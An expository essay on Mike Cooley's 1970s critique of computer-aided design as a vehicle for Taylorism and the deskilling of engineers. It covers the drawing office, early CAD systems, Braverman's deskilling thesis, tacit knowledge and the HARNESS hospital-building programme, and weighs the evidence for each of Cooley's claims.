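# Mike Cooley's critique of computer-aided design and the deskilling of engineers

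## Mike Cooley, the drawing office and the debate on deskilling

Mike Cooley (1934–2020) was an Irish-born design engineer, trade unionist and early critic of computer-aided design (CAD), the use of computers to calculate, draw, store and alter designs. He objected to how employers used computers, not to computers themselves. He thought CAD was bringing into the design office a style of management that had already removed much of the skill from factory work. Reducing the knowledge and judgement a job requires is usually called deskilling.

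Cooley worked as a designer at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft equipment, and held office in AUEW-TASS, the technical and supervisory section of Britain's engineering union. His earliest known publication on CAD, a union pamphlet, came out in 1972, when most British engineers had never seen a CAD system.

### The drawing office before CAD

The drawing office was the department where designers and draughtsmen turned a product idea into drawings that the workshop could build from. According to CICES's *Technical Drawing*, the steam-engine makers Boulton and Watt set up Britain's first mechanical engineering drawing office partly because their engines were the size of multi-storey buildings and, unlike drawings, could not be transported. From the 1860s, blueprinting made copies cheap enough for everyone involved in making the object to have one.

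In *The Impact of Electronics on the International Economic Setting*, a report for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the economist Raphael Kaplinsky (1982) divided design into four parts. The designer specified the problem, applied design principles to reach one or more possible solutions, and weighed these against the cost of making them and the price they would fetch. Often the best solution had to be redesigned. Draughtsmen in the drawing office put the result on paper, which went to the workshop and to the offices that kept track of stocks, costs and sales. On Kaplinsky's figures, design accounted for only about 15 per cent of total costs, but it determined how well the product would perform.

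In practice, the drawing office and the workshop influenced each other. The machines in the workshop limited what a designer could sensibly specify, and designers heard back about parts that were awkward to make.

Beginners started by copying. ALANCAD's memoir *Life in the Drawing Office* describes a boy of 16 who joined the firm of Keith Blackman in 1960 with a school certificate in technical drawing. His first job was to trace an old drawing and add a couple of modifications. His boss thought the lettering so poor that the boy spent the next week or so ruling parallel lines an eighth of an inch apart and printing the alphabet between them. Beames, in *Drawing Tools*, remembered drawings about 15 feet long in the office he entered in 1966, with boards and T-squares to match. Before a drawing went out, an experienced draughtsman would normally check it for wrong dimensions and for parts that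 would not fit together, since any mistake he missed could be carried into the finished metal.

Firms differed in how far they separated designing from drawing, and the division was already shifting before computers arrived. Cooley described the change to two researchers from the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, who interviewed CAD specialists in Britain in December 1979. *Computer Aided Design in Great Britain and the Federal Republic of Germany* (Rader and Wingert, 1981) reports him as saying that designers had traditionally served a seven-year apprenticeship, but that this ended in the mid-1960s and firms split the work between university graduates and detail draughtsmen, whom he called "drawers of lines". If he was right about the date, some of the division of labour in design offices is older than CAD, and a study that finds such a division in a CAD office cannot simply attribute it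 to the computer.

### What an early CAD system could do

Kaplinsky listed the equipment that a computer-aided design system needed. It included a computer with extra memory on disc or tape, an input device, and an output device, usually a plotter that drew the finished sheet. The input device was either a digitiser board, which converted the points of a drawing into numerical co-ordinates, or a screen on which the designer could build up and change the design directly. Basic graphics programs produced lines, circles, arcs and mirror images, which was enough for draughting. Engineering design also required separate "applications" programs, which were harder to write.

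In 1970 the American supplier Computervision shipped one of the first commercial machines, its Interact terminal, to Sperry Gyroscope. The terminal combined a digitiser and a plotter. *Computervision History* (Weisberg, 2008) describes how the operator copied a sketched part into the machine, looked at it on a screen, made changes and plotted the result. The machine was attractive because once a drawing was in the computer's memory, nobody had to trace it again to add two modifications, which had been the boy's first task at Keith Blackman.

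Many systems of the early 1970s used storage-tube screens, which held a picture without flicker and cost less than the older type. They were awkward to use, however, because any alteration meant redrawing the whole picture and the operator had to work in subdued light.

Some systems could also do without paper drawings. The computer could send the design to the workshop as co-ordinates, often on punched tape, and the tape could drive a machine tool under numerical control (NC), where coded instructions replace the machinist's hands. Changes in the drawing office could therefore affect work on the shop floor too.

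Aircraft and car makers had written their own programs in the 1960s, and from 1969 new companies set out to sell ready-made systems to firms that could not write their own. *How CAD Became Universal* (Wolfe, 2025) puts the cost of these systems at about 150,000 per workstation (presumably in US dollars), more than most manufacturing and construction firms could pay. When one minicomputer served several terminals, as Kaplinsky described, firms had an obvious reason to keep all of them busy.

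### Why government and industry wanted it

Britain's Ministry of Technology set up a Computer-Aided Design Centre in Cambridge. Jeremy Bray, answering for the ministry, said that many designers would be able to use the Centre's computer remotely at the same time, and to try several solutions to a problem in less time than one had taken before (Hansard, 1967). He said that design would become quicker and better and that manufacturing costs would fall. He estimated the cost at about £2½ million over the first five years.

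The Centre opened in 1968 with a Ferranti Atlas 2, a large computer that the maker had been unable to sell. In the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2018), Alan Clarke, who joined the staff in September 1972, recalled the working conditions. Some customers posted batches of punched cards to Cambridge and got printouts back two days later. Others dialled in from a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter. There were storage-tube screens for graphical work. At busy times the Atlas served about 27 terminals at once.

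The staff also had to promote CAD. Clarke wrote that most engineers had no idea what it was, and that on his second day he was at a promotional seminar at the Savoy Hotel. In the same year, the Department of Trade and Industry made the official case for CAD in a 71-page booklet, *Computer-Aided Design for Industry* (1972), which appeared within months of Cooley's pamphlet on the technology's implications.

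Industry took longer to convince than the ministry had hoped. By April 1969 an official committee had recommended ten CAD projects for possible contracts, but five failed to win the support of the industries concerned (Hansard, 1969). The Conservative government elected in 1970 kept the Centre but wanted a return on it. Its minister, Nicholas Ridley, told the Commons that there was no point in designing by computer unless it became profitable in the long run (Hansard, 1970).

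By the end of the decade the Centre's staff were attributing another motive to employers. Malcolm Sabin told Rader and Wingert that Britain had "a terrible shortage of skilled people" and that firms bought draughting equipment because they could not find draughtsmen and had to get more out of the ones they had. He saw no danger of redundancies. Cooley accepted that the shortage existed but said that employers had created it on purpose to make the new machines easier to introduce. He cited the end of the apprenticeship as evidence.

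Neither man was neutral, since Sabin's employer promoted CAD and Cooley spoke for the people it might replace. Sabin's account explains why CAD met so little resistance in Britain. Cooley's needs more evidence than he offered, because a cut in training would produce a shortage whether or not anyone intended it. He relied on David Noble's 1977 history of American engineering, which could support a general claim about how companies shape their workforce but not a claim about what British firms intended in the 1960s.

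CAD began to move into ordinary firms only after 1974, when the American company Prime released a minicomputer that a medium-sized engineering business could afford. It typically had two to four graphics terminals. Rader and Wingert roughly estimate that Britain still had only about 150 CAD systems in 1979. For most of the 1970s, Cooley was writing about a technology that few of his union's members had used.

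### From Lucas Aerospace to the Lucas Plan

Cooley did manual work before he became a designer. He served an apprenticeship at the sugar factory in Tuam, in the west of Ireland, where he worked as a welder and fitter. In the mid-1950s he went to Germany to study mechanical engineering at Bremen. After working for an engineering firm in Zurich, he moved to London in 1957. He worked for the aircraft maker de Havilland and joined Lucas Aerospace as a design engineer in 1962. He chaired the local branch of the technicians' union there and also served as the union's national president. He later took a doctorate in computer-aided design.

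In January 1976 the Lucas shop stewards, including Cooley, responded to the company's plans to cut thousands of jobs with their own plan. The Lucas Plan proposed more than 150 products, such as heat pumps and wind turbines, that the workforce had the skills to make instead of military equipment. Management rejected it, and in 1981 Lucas effectively dismissed Cooley, reportedly for spending too much time on union business.

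Cooley was unusual in being on good terms with both sides of the argument. CAD specialists knew and talked to him, and he arranged many of the two German researchers' interviews in 1979, including some with people who disagreed with him.

### The writings, 1972 to 1980

Cooley made his case several times, to different audiences. The engineering union published his 1972 pamphlet, *Computer aided design: its nature and implications*, for its members. No full text appears to be openly available, so his detailed views on CAD have to be drawn from his later work.

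Three years later he spoke to computer scientists at the annual conference of the German informatics society. In the abstract of Cooley (1975), published in *Computer Aided Design*, he criticised the belief that automation will free people from routine tasks and leave them to more creative ones, which he said the salesmen of expensive equipment had carefully nurtured. He also criticised his fellow designers and technologists for watching automation arrive on the shop floor with detachment, or with the "rather smug view" that it would never touch their own intellectual work.

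Cooley published two more pieces in 1976. "CAD: a trade union viewpoint" was a five-page paper for CAD '76, a conference of people who built and promoted CAD systems. In the proceedings it comes directly before Tom Maver's "Democracy in design decision making", which Cooley later cited as an example of the hopeful view of CAD common among academics. He wrote the other piece, *Contradictions of Science and Technology in the Productive Process* (Cooley, 1976), for the radical science movement, and it appeared in a collection edited by Hilary and Steven Rose. He opened it by telling progressive scientists that soul-searching within their own community was not enough. To understand the abuse of science, he argued, one had to look at the scientific process itself and the part it plays in a given society. An archive of Lucas Plan papers lists a copy under the names of Cooley, Rose and Rose, which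 suggests that some people involved in the Lucas campaign also read his argument about design.

In 1977 Cooley again wrote for specialists, publishing "Impact of CAD on the designer and the design function" in the journal *Computer-Aided Design*. In *Computerization: Taylor's Latest Disguise*, an article for scholars of work and industrial relations, Cooley (1980) called the computer a "Trojan Horse for Taylorism" and extended his argument from design to white-collar work in general. The same year, a small press in Slough first published *Architect or Bee?*, his book for general readers, which his wife, Shirley Cooley, compiled. Its title alludes to a passage in Marx's *Capital* contrasting a bee, which builds by instinct, with an architect, who first raises the structure in imagination.

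The book is the easiest of these to find, since publishers reissued it in 1982, 1987 and 2016. The 1975 conference paper, the chapter in the Roses' collection and the two journal articles are in academic publishers' archives, and the CAD '76 paper is in the proceedings volume. A later article, Cooley (1987) in *Human Centred Systems*, summarises the whole argument, and its references show which of his own works he relied on for which claim.

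### Taylorism, deskilling and Braverman

Taylorism takes its name from the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who called his method "scientific management". Managers study a job, break it into tasks, time each one and write instructions for workers to follow. Cooley quoted a passage in which Taylor wanted the worker to be told "just what he is to do and how he is to do it". Taylor held that any improvement the worker made on the instructions was "fatal to success". He wanted the managerial staff to take over the thinking part of the job.

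At first, Taylorism gave design offices more to do, because some of the planning taken from the shop floor went to designers. Their work became more intellectual as the machinists' work became less so. According to Cooley, design offices remained a refuge for about seventy years, where people could follow a job from start to finish and took an interest in it. He later thought it had been naive to believe that Taylorism would not reach the design office.

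Taylorism is a way of managing, and deskilling is an effect it may or may not have, though the debate often conflated them. A firm could time its designers closely and still need everything they knew, while a good program could make some of their knowledge unnecessary even if nobody timed their work. Cooley's argument combines the two, so he needs evidence for both.

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) put deskilling at the centre of academic debate. Braverman, who had spent fourteen years as a skilled metalworker before going into publishing, wanted to explain why some accounts of automation held that modern work demanded more and more training, while others held that it was becoming more subdivided and mindless. He found his answer in the labour process, the way an employer organises and controls work after hiring. Employers buy working time rather than a fixed amount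 of work, so they have a reason to control how the work is done. Braverman argued that managers do this by separating conception from execution, so that a few people plan and the rest carry out tasks that require little knowledge and are cheap to fill. He saw Taylorism as the plainest statement of this policy and machinery as a way to extend it, and he traced the process from the factory into the office. Critics soon objected, among other things, that he had left out workers' resistance and their own view of their situation.

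Cooley's pamphlet came out two years before Braverman's book, so the book was not the source of his interest in the subject, though he later cited it in support. In his 1987 article, he cites the pamphlet for the fear that intellectual work would soon suffer what skilled manual work already had, and in the next sentence he cites Braverman for the larger claim that this belongs to a historical process leading to deskilling. He also cites the CAD '76 paper for the image of CAD as a Trojan horse that carries Taylorism into design. Going by his citations, the warning to designers dates from 1972, but the earliest source he gave for the link between CAD and Taylorism is from 1976, two years after Braverman's book.

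## How Cooley argued that CAD divides, speeds up and controls design work

Cooley described Taylorism in design offices before he called it that. In an article for the American magazine Computers and Automation (1973), he reported that Rolls-Royce had tried, about two years earlier, to impose new conditions on members of his union at its Bristol plant. The company wanted them to accept shift work "in order to exploit high capital equipment". It also wanted to divide their work into basic elements, set a time for each and compare it with the time people took. The union stopped this by industrial action. Cooley had therefore published much of his later argument by March 1973, a year before Braverman's book.

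Cooley later compared the computer to a Trojan horse. A firm buys it as an aid to drawing and calculation, and the designers accept it as one, but it also brings time measurement and closer supervision, which they might have refused if management had proposed them openly. Management at Bristol did propose them openly, and lost. Rader and Wingert compared Cooley's successive writings and found that in 1972 he worried mainly about shift work and the loss of traditional skills, and that by 1976 Taylorism had become his central concern. But a sentence they quote from the 1972 text already compares the person at the machine, whose job is to follow a pointer, to part of "a closed-loop control system".

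Put in order, the argument makes five claims:

1. Employers divide work into smaller tasks because this makes it cheaper and easier to control.
2. They can divide mental work in the same way as manual work.
3. Computers cost so much, and go out of date so quickly, that employers have to keep them running. They therefore bring in shifts and let the machine set the pace.
4. A program settles in advance some decisions that designers used to make, so whoever specifies the program gains control over the design.
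5. Designers therefore lose autonomy and bargaining power, and turn to trade unions as manual workers did before them.

Some of these claims could be true even if others were false. A program can restrict a designer whether the machine is cheap or expensive, and an employer can divide design work without a machine.

### Babbage and the price of mental work

Cooley supported his claim about mental work by citing Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Babbage wrote in 1832 that the division of labour applied "with equal success to mental as well as mechanical operations". Cooley thought this should have warned designers, since a founder of computing had anticipated Taylor, and had done so for intellectual work.

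Babbage's example was a set of mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony produced for the French government in the 1790s. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second small group turned them into numbers to work from. Sixty to eighty people then did the remaining calculations, and most of them knew little arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. Babbage saw that an employer who splits a job this way can pay for only as much skill as each part needs, instead of paying one skilled person's full rate even for the easy parts.

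An example with invented wages shows how much an employer can save by splitting a design job. Suppose the job takes ten hours, of which only two need a skilled designer. If a designer earning £6 an hour does all of it, the job costs £60. If the designer does the two skilled hours and a junior earning £2 an hour does the other eight, it costs £12 plus £16, or £28. Even if the junior took twice as long, the employer would still save £16. But the example leaves out the time the designer spends explaining and checking the junior's work. Five hours and twenty minutes of that would use up the whole £32 saving. Splitting the job therefore saves money only if the skilled work can be separated fairly cleanly from the rest, and Cooley doubted that it could.

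Firms divided some mental work before they had computers. In the development department of a car plant, Rader and Wingert learned that large groups of young women with a fairly elementary education had once done nothing but vibration calculations. This is very close to what Babbage described, but Cooley's own example is less so. In Computers and Automation he wrote that a British draughtsman of the 1930s could design a component, calculate the stresses on it, choose the material, decide how to lubricate it and write the test specification. By the 1970s a different specialist did each of these. But a metallurgist is not a cheap substitute for a draughtsman, and Cooley himself attributed the change to the growing complexity of technology. The draughtsman's job had become narrower, but it does not follow that design had become cheaper or that anyone had divided the work to control it.

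A better example of Taylor's method appeared in 1974, when the journal *Work Study* published an anonymous scheme for classifying mental work. It listed basic "mental motions", such as looking, reading, comparing and recalling, modelled on the units that time-study engineers used for hand movements. The inventors planned eventually to give each one a standard time. In *New Scientist* the following year, Cooley wrote that employers would use such research, whether or not it was good science, "to mould their intellectual workers to the mental production line". Rader and Wingert objected that the scheme was circular, because its inventors had used the computer as their model of the brain and then proposed to measure people by it. The inventors admitted that it covered only very simple mental work, so while it is good evidence of a wish to time thinking, it does not show that anyone knew how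 to time design.

Rader and Wingert therefore preferred to call what was happening to mental work "mechanization". They kept "Taylorism" for cases where a rigid division of labour confines people to a small area of work. The distinction seems right, because a firm can use a machine for its calculations without restricting its designers in this way.

The economist Andrew Friedman raised a more general objection to the claim that employers divide work in order to control it. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), he argued that managers can supervise workers in detail, but can also grant them what he called "responsible autonomy", giving them status and discretion in the hope that they will use both for the firm's benefit. This fairly describes the old design office as Cooley remembered it. Friedman's argument also suggests that employers would be most careful with workers they could not easily replace,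 and in the 1970s British firms were short of draughtsmen. Cooley therefore had to explain why employers would give up an arrangement that had suited them for decades, and he pointed to the price of the equipment.

### Why an expensive machine had to be kept busy

According to Rader and Wingert, Cooley emphasized the cost of equipment more than Braverman did. In his account, employers have to use expensive machines intensively, so they need tighter control over the people who work at them.

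Cooley gave rough figures in Computers and Automation, without sources. A hundred years earlier, the most complicated lathe available cost ten men's annual wages, and its buyer could expect it to last his lifetime. A comparable numerically controlled lathe, with everything needed to prepare its tapes, cost about a hundred men's annual wages, and computerised equipment was obsolete in three to five years. If the old lathe lasted forty years, it cost a quarter of one man's wage each year. The new one, written off over four years, cost twenty-five men's wages each year. Even when three men worked it in shifts, each hour of machine time cost about eight times the operator's hourly wage.

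Given these figures, an employer would have reason to want night shifts and to object to tea breaks. Cooley expected designers and other office staff to come under the same pressure. He wrote that a mathematician would have to have his work ready when the computer needed it, just as a Ford worker had to have the wheel ready when the car came past.

He also thought that shift work would damage people's lives outside the office. He cited a West German survey that found ulcers eight times as common among people on rotating shifts, and other surveys that found a divorce rate about 50 per cent higher than normal. He did not identify the surveys, and such comparisons cannot separate the effects of shift work from other differences between shift workers and other people.

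Cooley's economic reasoning about shifts is sound, but it depends on the price of computers. Once a computer costs much less than the wages of the person using it, employers don't need night shifts to recover its cost, and they lose little when it stands idle over lunch. His argument therefore applies best to the shared systems of the 1970s, and he gave no reason to expect the same pressure from cheap computers.

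### Two figures on pace

Cooley used two figures to show how hard CAD could drive a designer, and the more striking one came from his own union. In Computers and Automation he wrote that the union had identified areas of design where interactive graphics raised the designer's decision-making rate by 1,900 per cent. That is a twentyfold increase, so a designer who had made one decision a minute would make one every three seconds. Cooley used the figure again in 1987, adding only that the union had found such cases in certain types of mechanical engineering design.

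He did not name a firm, describe the task or explain what counted as a decision in either article, or say how long anyone kept up the new rate. The claim can be traced only to the union's own statement, so there is no way to establish what was measured.

Even if the figure is correct, it may not mean that designers had less time to think. Suppose a designer spends thirty-eight minutes calculating before each decision and two minutes making it. If a computer does the calculation almost instantly, the designer can make a decision every two minutes instead of every forty, a twentyfold increase, and still think about each one for as long as before. The designer may still find the day more tiring without the slower work between decisions, and may miss the chance to notice mistakes while calculating. The work is more intense, but in a different way than if the designer had three seconds to decide.

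The other figure is about fatigue. Cooley wrote that experiments had shown an engineer's "design efficiency" at a screen falling by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second. He cited a paper that A. Bernholz gave at a 1973 conference on CAD in Eindhoven. He did not say how Bernholz defined efficiency, how many engineers took part or what they were designing, so it is unclear what the experiments measured. It is also unclear whether the second fall is measured from the engineer's starting level, which would leave 20 to 30 per cent of that level after two hours, or from the level after the first hour, which would leave only 12 to 21 per cent.

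The fatigue figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that employers would insist on continuous work. If engineers really lost most of their efficiency within two hours, an employer would do better to have several of them take turns at the screen, which would keep the machine busy without exhausting anyone. Cooley could have answered that employers did not know about the research or did not care, but he would have needed evidence from actual offices.

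Cooley did have some support for the general worry about strain. He reported that the International Labour Office had recommended safeguards against nervous fatigue among white-collar workers in 1975. A working party of the International Federation for Information Processing went further and suggested making it a punishable offence to cause mental hazards through "inhumanely designed computer systems". These proposals show that other people took the problem seriously, but they do not measure it.

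Designers might also set a fast pace themselves. The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he reported that the operators treated beating their production quotas as a game, and that by playing it they went along with the system that set the quotas. Designers at a screen might similarly speed up with no manager timing them, because quick answers are absorbing. This would make the intensification of their work harder to see and harder for a union to oppose. It would also mean that a fast pace is not in itself evidence of management control.

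### Decisions fixed in the program

Cooley's clearest example of a program that took decisions away from its users was HARNESS, a system for designing buildings. He said it treated a building as a communication route, along which the architect arranged elements already stored in the computer. The architect could choose where to put these elements but could not add new ones, which Cooley compared to playing with a sophisticated Lego set.

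Standard parts and office rules limited designers long before computers did, but designers could read the rules and argue with them. The assumptions in a program are often much harder to find. Bob Kenyon, a computer specialist, told Rader and Wingert about a hospital-planning program he had worked on. It placed rooms near each other according to the expected traffic between them, so somebody had to decide whether a doctor's journey mattered more than a patient's or a porter's. Kenyon said that many such programs contained assumptions like this that users could neither see nor change, though his own team had at least made some of them adjustable.

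People much more favourable to CAD agreed with Cooley on this point. In a 1977 world survey of CAD that Rader and Wingert quote, Malcolm Sabin of the CAD Centre wrote with József Hatvany and William Newman that much of the basic decision-making power had passed to "those who write the design programs". They recommended involving senior designers in writing the programs, or giving the job to someone whose authority nobody would challenge. They warned that designers would otherwise tend to reject the whole system.

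This is probably the best-supported part of Cooley's argument, and it does not depend on the price of computers. But it does not show that management gains the control that designers lose. If senior designers write the program, control moves to them from junior designers. If the firm buys it from a supplier, a programmer at another company may make the important choices, and the firm's managers may understand those choices no better than its designers do. Cooley's conclusion follows where managers specify the program, or choose one because it limits what designers can do, but he would have to show this case by case.

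### Proletarianisation and the unions

Cooley thought that all this would proletarianise designers, bringing them closer to the conditions and weak bargaining position of manual workers. In Computers and Automation he predicted that this process would go further as more computers entered white-collar work. Graduates who would once never have considered joining a "real trade union" were already finding that they needed one.

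Cooley thought older designers were especially vulnerable. At the CAD '76 conference, in a passage that Rader and Wingert quote, he said that these designers had spent their lives building the know-how that now went into software packages. Employers then replaced them with new graduates, and the older designers' status and salaries began to fall. In 1973 he had already objected to the phrase "careers de-escalation", which some people were using for what should happen to staff past their peak performance age. A list in the *Sunday Times* had put that age at 29 or 30 for some professions.

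Using a restrictive system could also make it harder to change jobs. Cooley reported that local authority architects had told a British Computer Society meeting about colleagues who had used systems like HARNESS for two or three years and then struggled to find ordinary architectural work, because employers regarded them as deskilled. The story is second-hand and gives no numbers, but it shows how employers' belief that someone was deskilled could weaken that person's bargaining position, even if the person had forgotten nothing.

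Cooley wanted the unions to respond by demanding a 35-hour week, longer holidays and protection for older staff. He also wanted them to resist job evaluation schemes that labelled data preparation "women's work" and paid less for it. He said they should take industrial action if necessary.

The Bristol dispute supports Cooley on the value of a union, but the technical staff won, which counts against the idea that they were losing their bargaining power. Expensive equipment gave employers a reason to tighten control, but it may also have helped designers, because a strike that leaves a costly computer idle hurts the employer more than one that leaves a row of drawing boards empty. Whether designers used this advantage would depend on whether they saw themselves as workers with a common interest. Burawoy's operators all worked under the same conditions, yet they still spent much of their energy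 on beating the quota.

### Whether skill falls overall

Cooley took from Braverman the larger claim that the way industry then used technology would inevitably deskill people. The sociologist Paul Attewell challenged this claim in "The Deskilling Controversy" (1987). He argued, among other things, that case studies of particular trades could not show what was happening to skill across the economy, because one occupation may lose skill while a more skilled one grows. The management scholar Paul Adler went further in "Marx, Machines, and Skill" (1990), arguing that work under capitalism tended in the long run to require more skill, even if many workers lost out along the way.

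Braverman had anticipated part of this objection. In the last chapter of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, he argued that skill appeared to rise in the official figures because of how officials classified jobs. They counted machine tenders as semi-skilled even if they had little to learn, and farm labourers as unskilled regardless of what they knew. He also pointed out that longer schooling does not prove that jobs have become more demanding. These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but they do not show that skill fell.

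Later defenders of Braverman tended to make his claim less absolute. Peter Armstrong argued in 1988 that Braverman had described a tendency of the whole system, which local conditions could interrupt or reverse for a time. On this reading, Friedman's autonomous workers don't contradict the theory. But it is hard to say what would contradict it unless its defenders specify how long an exception can last. This reading also gives less support to Cooley, who needed the tendency to operate in a particular occupation within a few years.

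In "Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI" (2024), John Bellamy Foster, editor of the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, returned to a different side of Braverman's book fifty years after it came out. Braverman had thought that machinery could reunite the divided parts of a job, and that employers kept them apart to get cheap labour and control. This is closer to Cooley's view than the idea that deskilling is inevitable. Asked whether technological change was good or bad, Cooley wrote in Computers and Automation that it depended "entirely on how technology is used, and who controls it".

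## Tacit skill and the attempt to separate creative from routine design

Automating design requires deciding which parts of the work to give the computer, and the early promoters of CAD thought it should take the dull parts. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "symbiosis" in which people and computers would each do what they did best. Steven Coons, who ran the computer-aided design group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the idea to designers. In *Computer-Aided Design*, Coons (1966) described moments of discovery separated by long stretches of work that was "noncreative but necessary". He argued that if computers did that work, designers would be free to invent. He pointed out that a mathematician can carry the strategy of a proof in his head, but nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers without pencil and paper.

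Cooley agreed that people are slow, inconsistent, unreliable and highly creative, while machines are fast, consistent, reliable and totally non-creative. But he did not think this meant that design could be divided into creative work for people and routine work for machines.

### Why Cooley thought nobody could split design

Cooley argued that designers move back and forth between routine and creative work rather than finishing the routine part first. A designer gathers some figures, judges what they mean, and uses that judgement to decide what to work out next. The mixture of calculation and judgement varies with the product. Even a complete list of a job's routine parts would not show where the designer's judgement was needed. Cooley wrote that nobody could separate the two elements and then recombine them "like some kind of chemical compound". He saw the attempt as a new form of Taylorism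 that divided a single person's thinking.

An example with invented figures shows what he meant. A designer has to size a flat steel bracket that sticks out from a machine frame and carries a pump. The pump weighs 400 newtons (about 40 kilograms) and sits 150 mm from the frame, so the bending moment at the frame is 400 × 150 = 60,000 newton-millimetres. The greatest stress in the bracket is six times the moment, divided by the width and by the square of the thickness. If the bracket is 40 mm wide and the designer allows a stress of 90 newtons per square millimetre, the square of the thickness is 360,000 ÷ 3,600 = 100, so the bracket has to be 10 mm thick.

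Someone who works this out by hand may notice that halving the 150 mm distance would allow a plate just over 7 mm thick. He may also notice that the bolts have to resist the same moment as the plate. If the upper bolt is 50 mm above the edge on which the bracket would pivot, the pull on it is 60,000 ÷ 50 = 1,200 newtons, three times the weight of the pump. When he draws the bolt, he may find that the pump leaves no room for a spanner.

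If a program gives only the answer "10 mm", he may notice none of this. A beginner who thinks the bracket looks weak can ask for 12 mm plate, which lowers the stress in the plate but doesn't change the pull on the bolt. Cooley told Rader and Wingert about a similar habit. He said experienced beam designers knew where the load would concentrate and analysed those places, while an unskilled person with a CAD system could just use a thicker beam whenever one bent too much.

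But a better program could have shown the designer all of this. If he could slide the pump along the bracket on the screen and watch the stress in the plate and the pull on the bolt change, he might learn more in a minute than from a page of arithmetic. Designers had also used slide rules and printed tables for generations without losing their judgement. So Cooley's argument supports the conclusion that nobody can fix the boundary between creative and routine work in advance, and that the designer therefore has to be able to see the intermediate steps and intervene in them. It does not show that designers must do their own sums.

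Coons came close to conceding this. He described design as a learning process in which the designer starts with only a vague idea of what he wants and has to find out what the problem is. If so, some of the learning may happen during the tedious parts. Coons also described drawing an angle bracket with Sketchpad, an MIT program completed in 1962. The designer could draw the bracket, add a hole and fit a rivet to it, but the program handled only geometry. The designer could not specify that a line stood for metal of a certain thickness, so he still had to relate the drawing to the strength of the part himself.

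Cooley told a story about what happens when nobody makes that connection. A designer using CAD put a decimal point one place too far to the right in the design of an igniter for an aero engine, a part about the size of a car's spark plug, and the workshop made it ten times too big. Some skilled workmen put it on the designer's desk as a joke, and he did not see what was wrong. Cooley did not name the firm or give a date, and people misplaced decimal points long before CAD. But a slide rule gives only the digits of an answer, so designers who used one had to keep estimating how big things ought to be in order to place the decimal point.

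### What tacit knowledge is

The designer who knows at a glance that an igniter is too big is using tacit knowledge, which a practitioner cannot fully state as rules. The architect and engineer Santiago Calatrava seems to have a good deal of it. In *CAD and creativity*, Lawson (2002) reports that Calatrava sketches structures freehand in watercolour, and that the sizes his staff then calculate with their engineering software are often very close to those in the sketches.

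Tacit knowledge is different from manual dexterity, though the two are easily confused because draughtsmen had both. Lawson, who developed CAD systems for architects, taught a student who had a good spatial imagination but drew badly, so he designed only what he could draw. His degree work was dull. After a year at a firm that used CAD, he came back, produced excellent designs and won a prize. The computer had made up for his poor drawing without harming his judgement of form.

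Much of what an experienced designer knows is unwritten but could be written down. He may know that a certain foundry's castings always come in slightly undersize, and he could put that in a note for his successor. If a competent newcomer could act on the note as well as he does, the knowledge was never tacit. Tacit knowledge also differs from creativity, since a draughtsman may be able to tell that a plate looks too thin without ever having an original idea.

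Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester whose work Cooley admired, told Rader and Wingert that designers take account of many considerations that they cannot recall at will but that come to mind when they matter. This observation is probably the best support for Cooley's argument. A designer asked to list everything he checks on a bracket might forget to include whether a spanner will fit, though he would think of it as soon as he drew the bolt. If he never draws the bolt, he may not get the chance to use that knowledge.

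Once he has thought of the spanner, someone can add a clearance check to the program. *Gerry Stahl's assembled texts volume #2* points out that designers produce a good deal of explicit knowledge in their ordinary work, and that computers can store it. The boundary between creative and routine design therefore moves. In *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*, Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, held that design knowledge is mainly tacit and that people reveal it only by designing. Even if he was right, it does not follow that any particular piece of that knowledge must stay tacit.

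On their trip, Rader and Wingert heard from Cooley about three scientists with doctorates who spent three years trying to define the shape of an engine's afterburner mathematically. The scientists then visited one of the company's plants and found that a draughtsman and a metalworker had already made the shape. One of the scientists remarked that the men might have built it, "but they didn't know what they were doing".

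The other story came from Arthur Llewelyn, a former director of the government's CAD Centre in Cambridge. A glider builder who knew nothing about computers drew a fuselage on a screen, based on what he knew flew well. The Centre's staff checked the shape against the equations for lift and drag and found that it should be two feet longer. The builder said the new version was like one he had made five years before, which had flown really well, though he had never known why.

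Both craftsmen could make a good shape that they could not explain. The mathematics did not help the first, but it gave the second, a glider builder, a better fuselage. This may be because the glider builder started the design and judged the result himself, which is roughly the arrangement Cooley wanted.

### HARNESS, the architect and the bee

Cooley thought that HARNESS, the hospital-building system he had likened to Lego, took this role away from architects, who could only arrange the parts stored in it. To explain his objection, he used the passage from *Capital* that gave his book its title, in which Marx writes that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, imagines a building before putting it up. He concluded that HARNESS reduced architects to "bee-like behaviour", since somebody else had already imagined the parts.

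Comparing the architect to a bee works better as an image than as an argument. An architect who fits a dozen standard departments onto a sloping site has less to imagine than before, but he still has a whole hospital in mind before anyone builds it.

The passage is also hard to reconcile with Cooley's own account of design. If an architect really finished the building in his imagination first, a computer could do the rest of the design work without much loss, as Coons had hoped. But Cooley's argument depends on the idea taking shape while the designer calculates and draws. The two views are compatible only if drawing counts as part of the imagining. Architects differ about this. Lawson quotes the Dutch architect Herman Hertzberger, who insisted that thought should come before drawing but admitted that a drawing sometimes inspired him. Schön, by contrast, described an architect holding a conversation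 with the drawing.

HARNESS, which Cooley called a software package, began as a building policy. The historian Alistair Fair (2018), in *Modernization of our Hospital System*, traces it to the Ministry of Health's search for cheaper and quicker ways to build the many new hospitals the government had promised in 1962. The ministry started work on standard wards in 1965. By 1969 its architects were planning whole hospitals from standard departments that branched off a corridor carrying the main services. One of them thought most departments would fit into a strip about 15 metres wide. The architects took the name from the wiring harness of a car, though Cooley thought it suggested restraint, "appropriately enough".

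In November 1970, the health minister Michael Alison told the Commons about Harness's standard designs for departments, which would fit together on a wide variety of sites (Hansard, 1970). He did not mention computers, but they were part of the programme. *Development Control Plan Sub System*, a planning document from the period, describes Harness as "already exploring" computer-aided design, and Fair describes programs, written with the help of Cambridge University researchers, that produced workable layouts for comparison within days.

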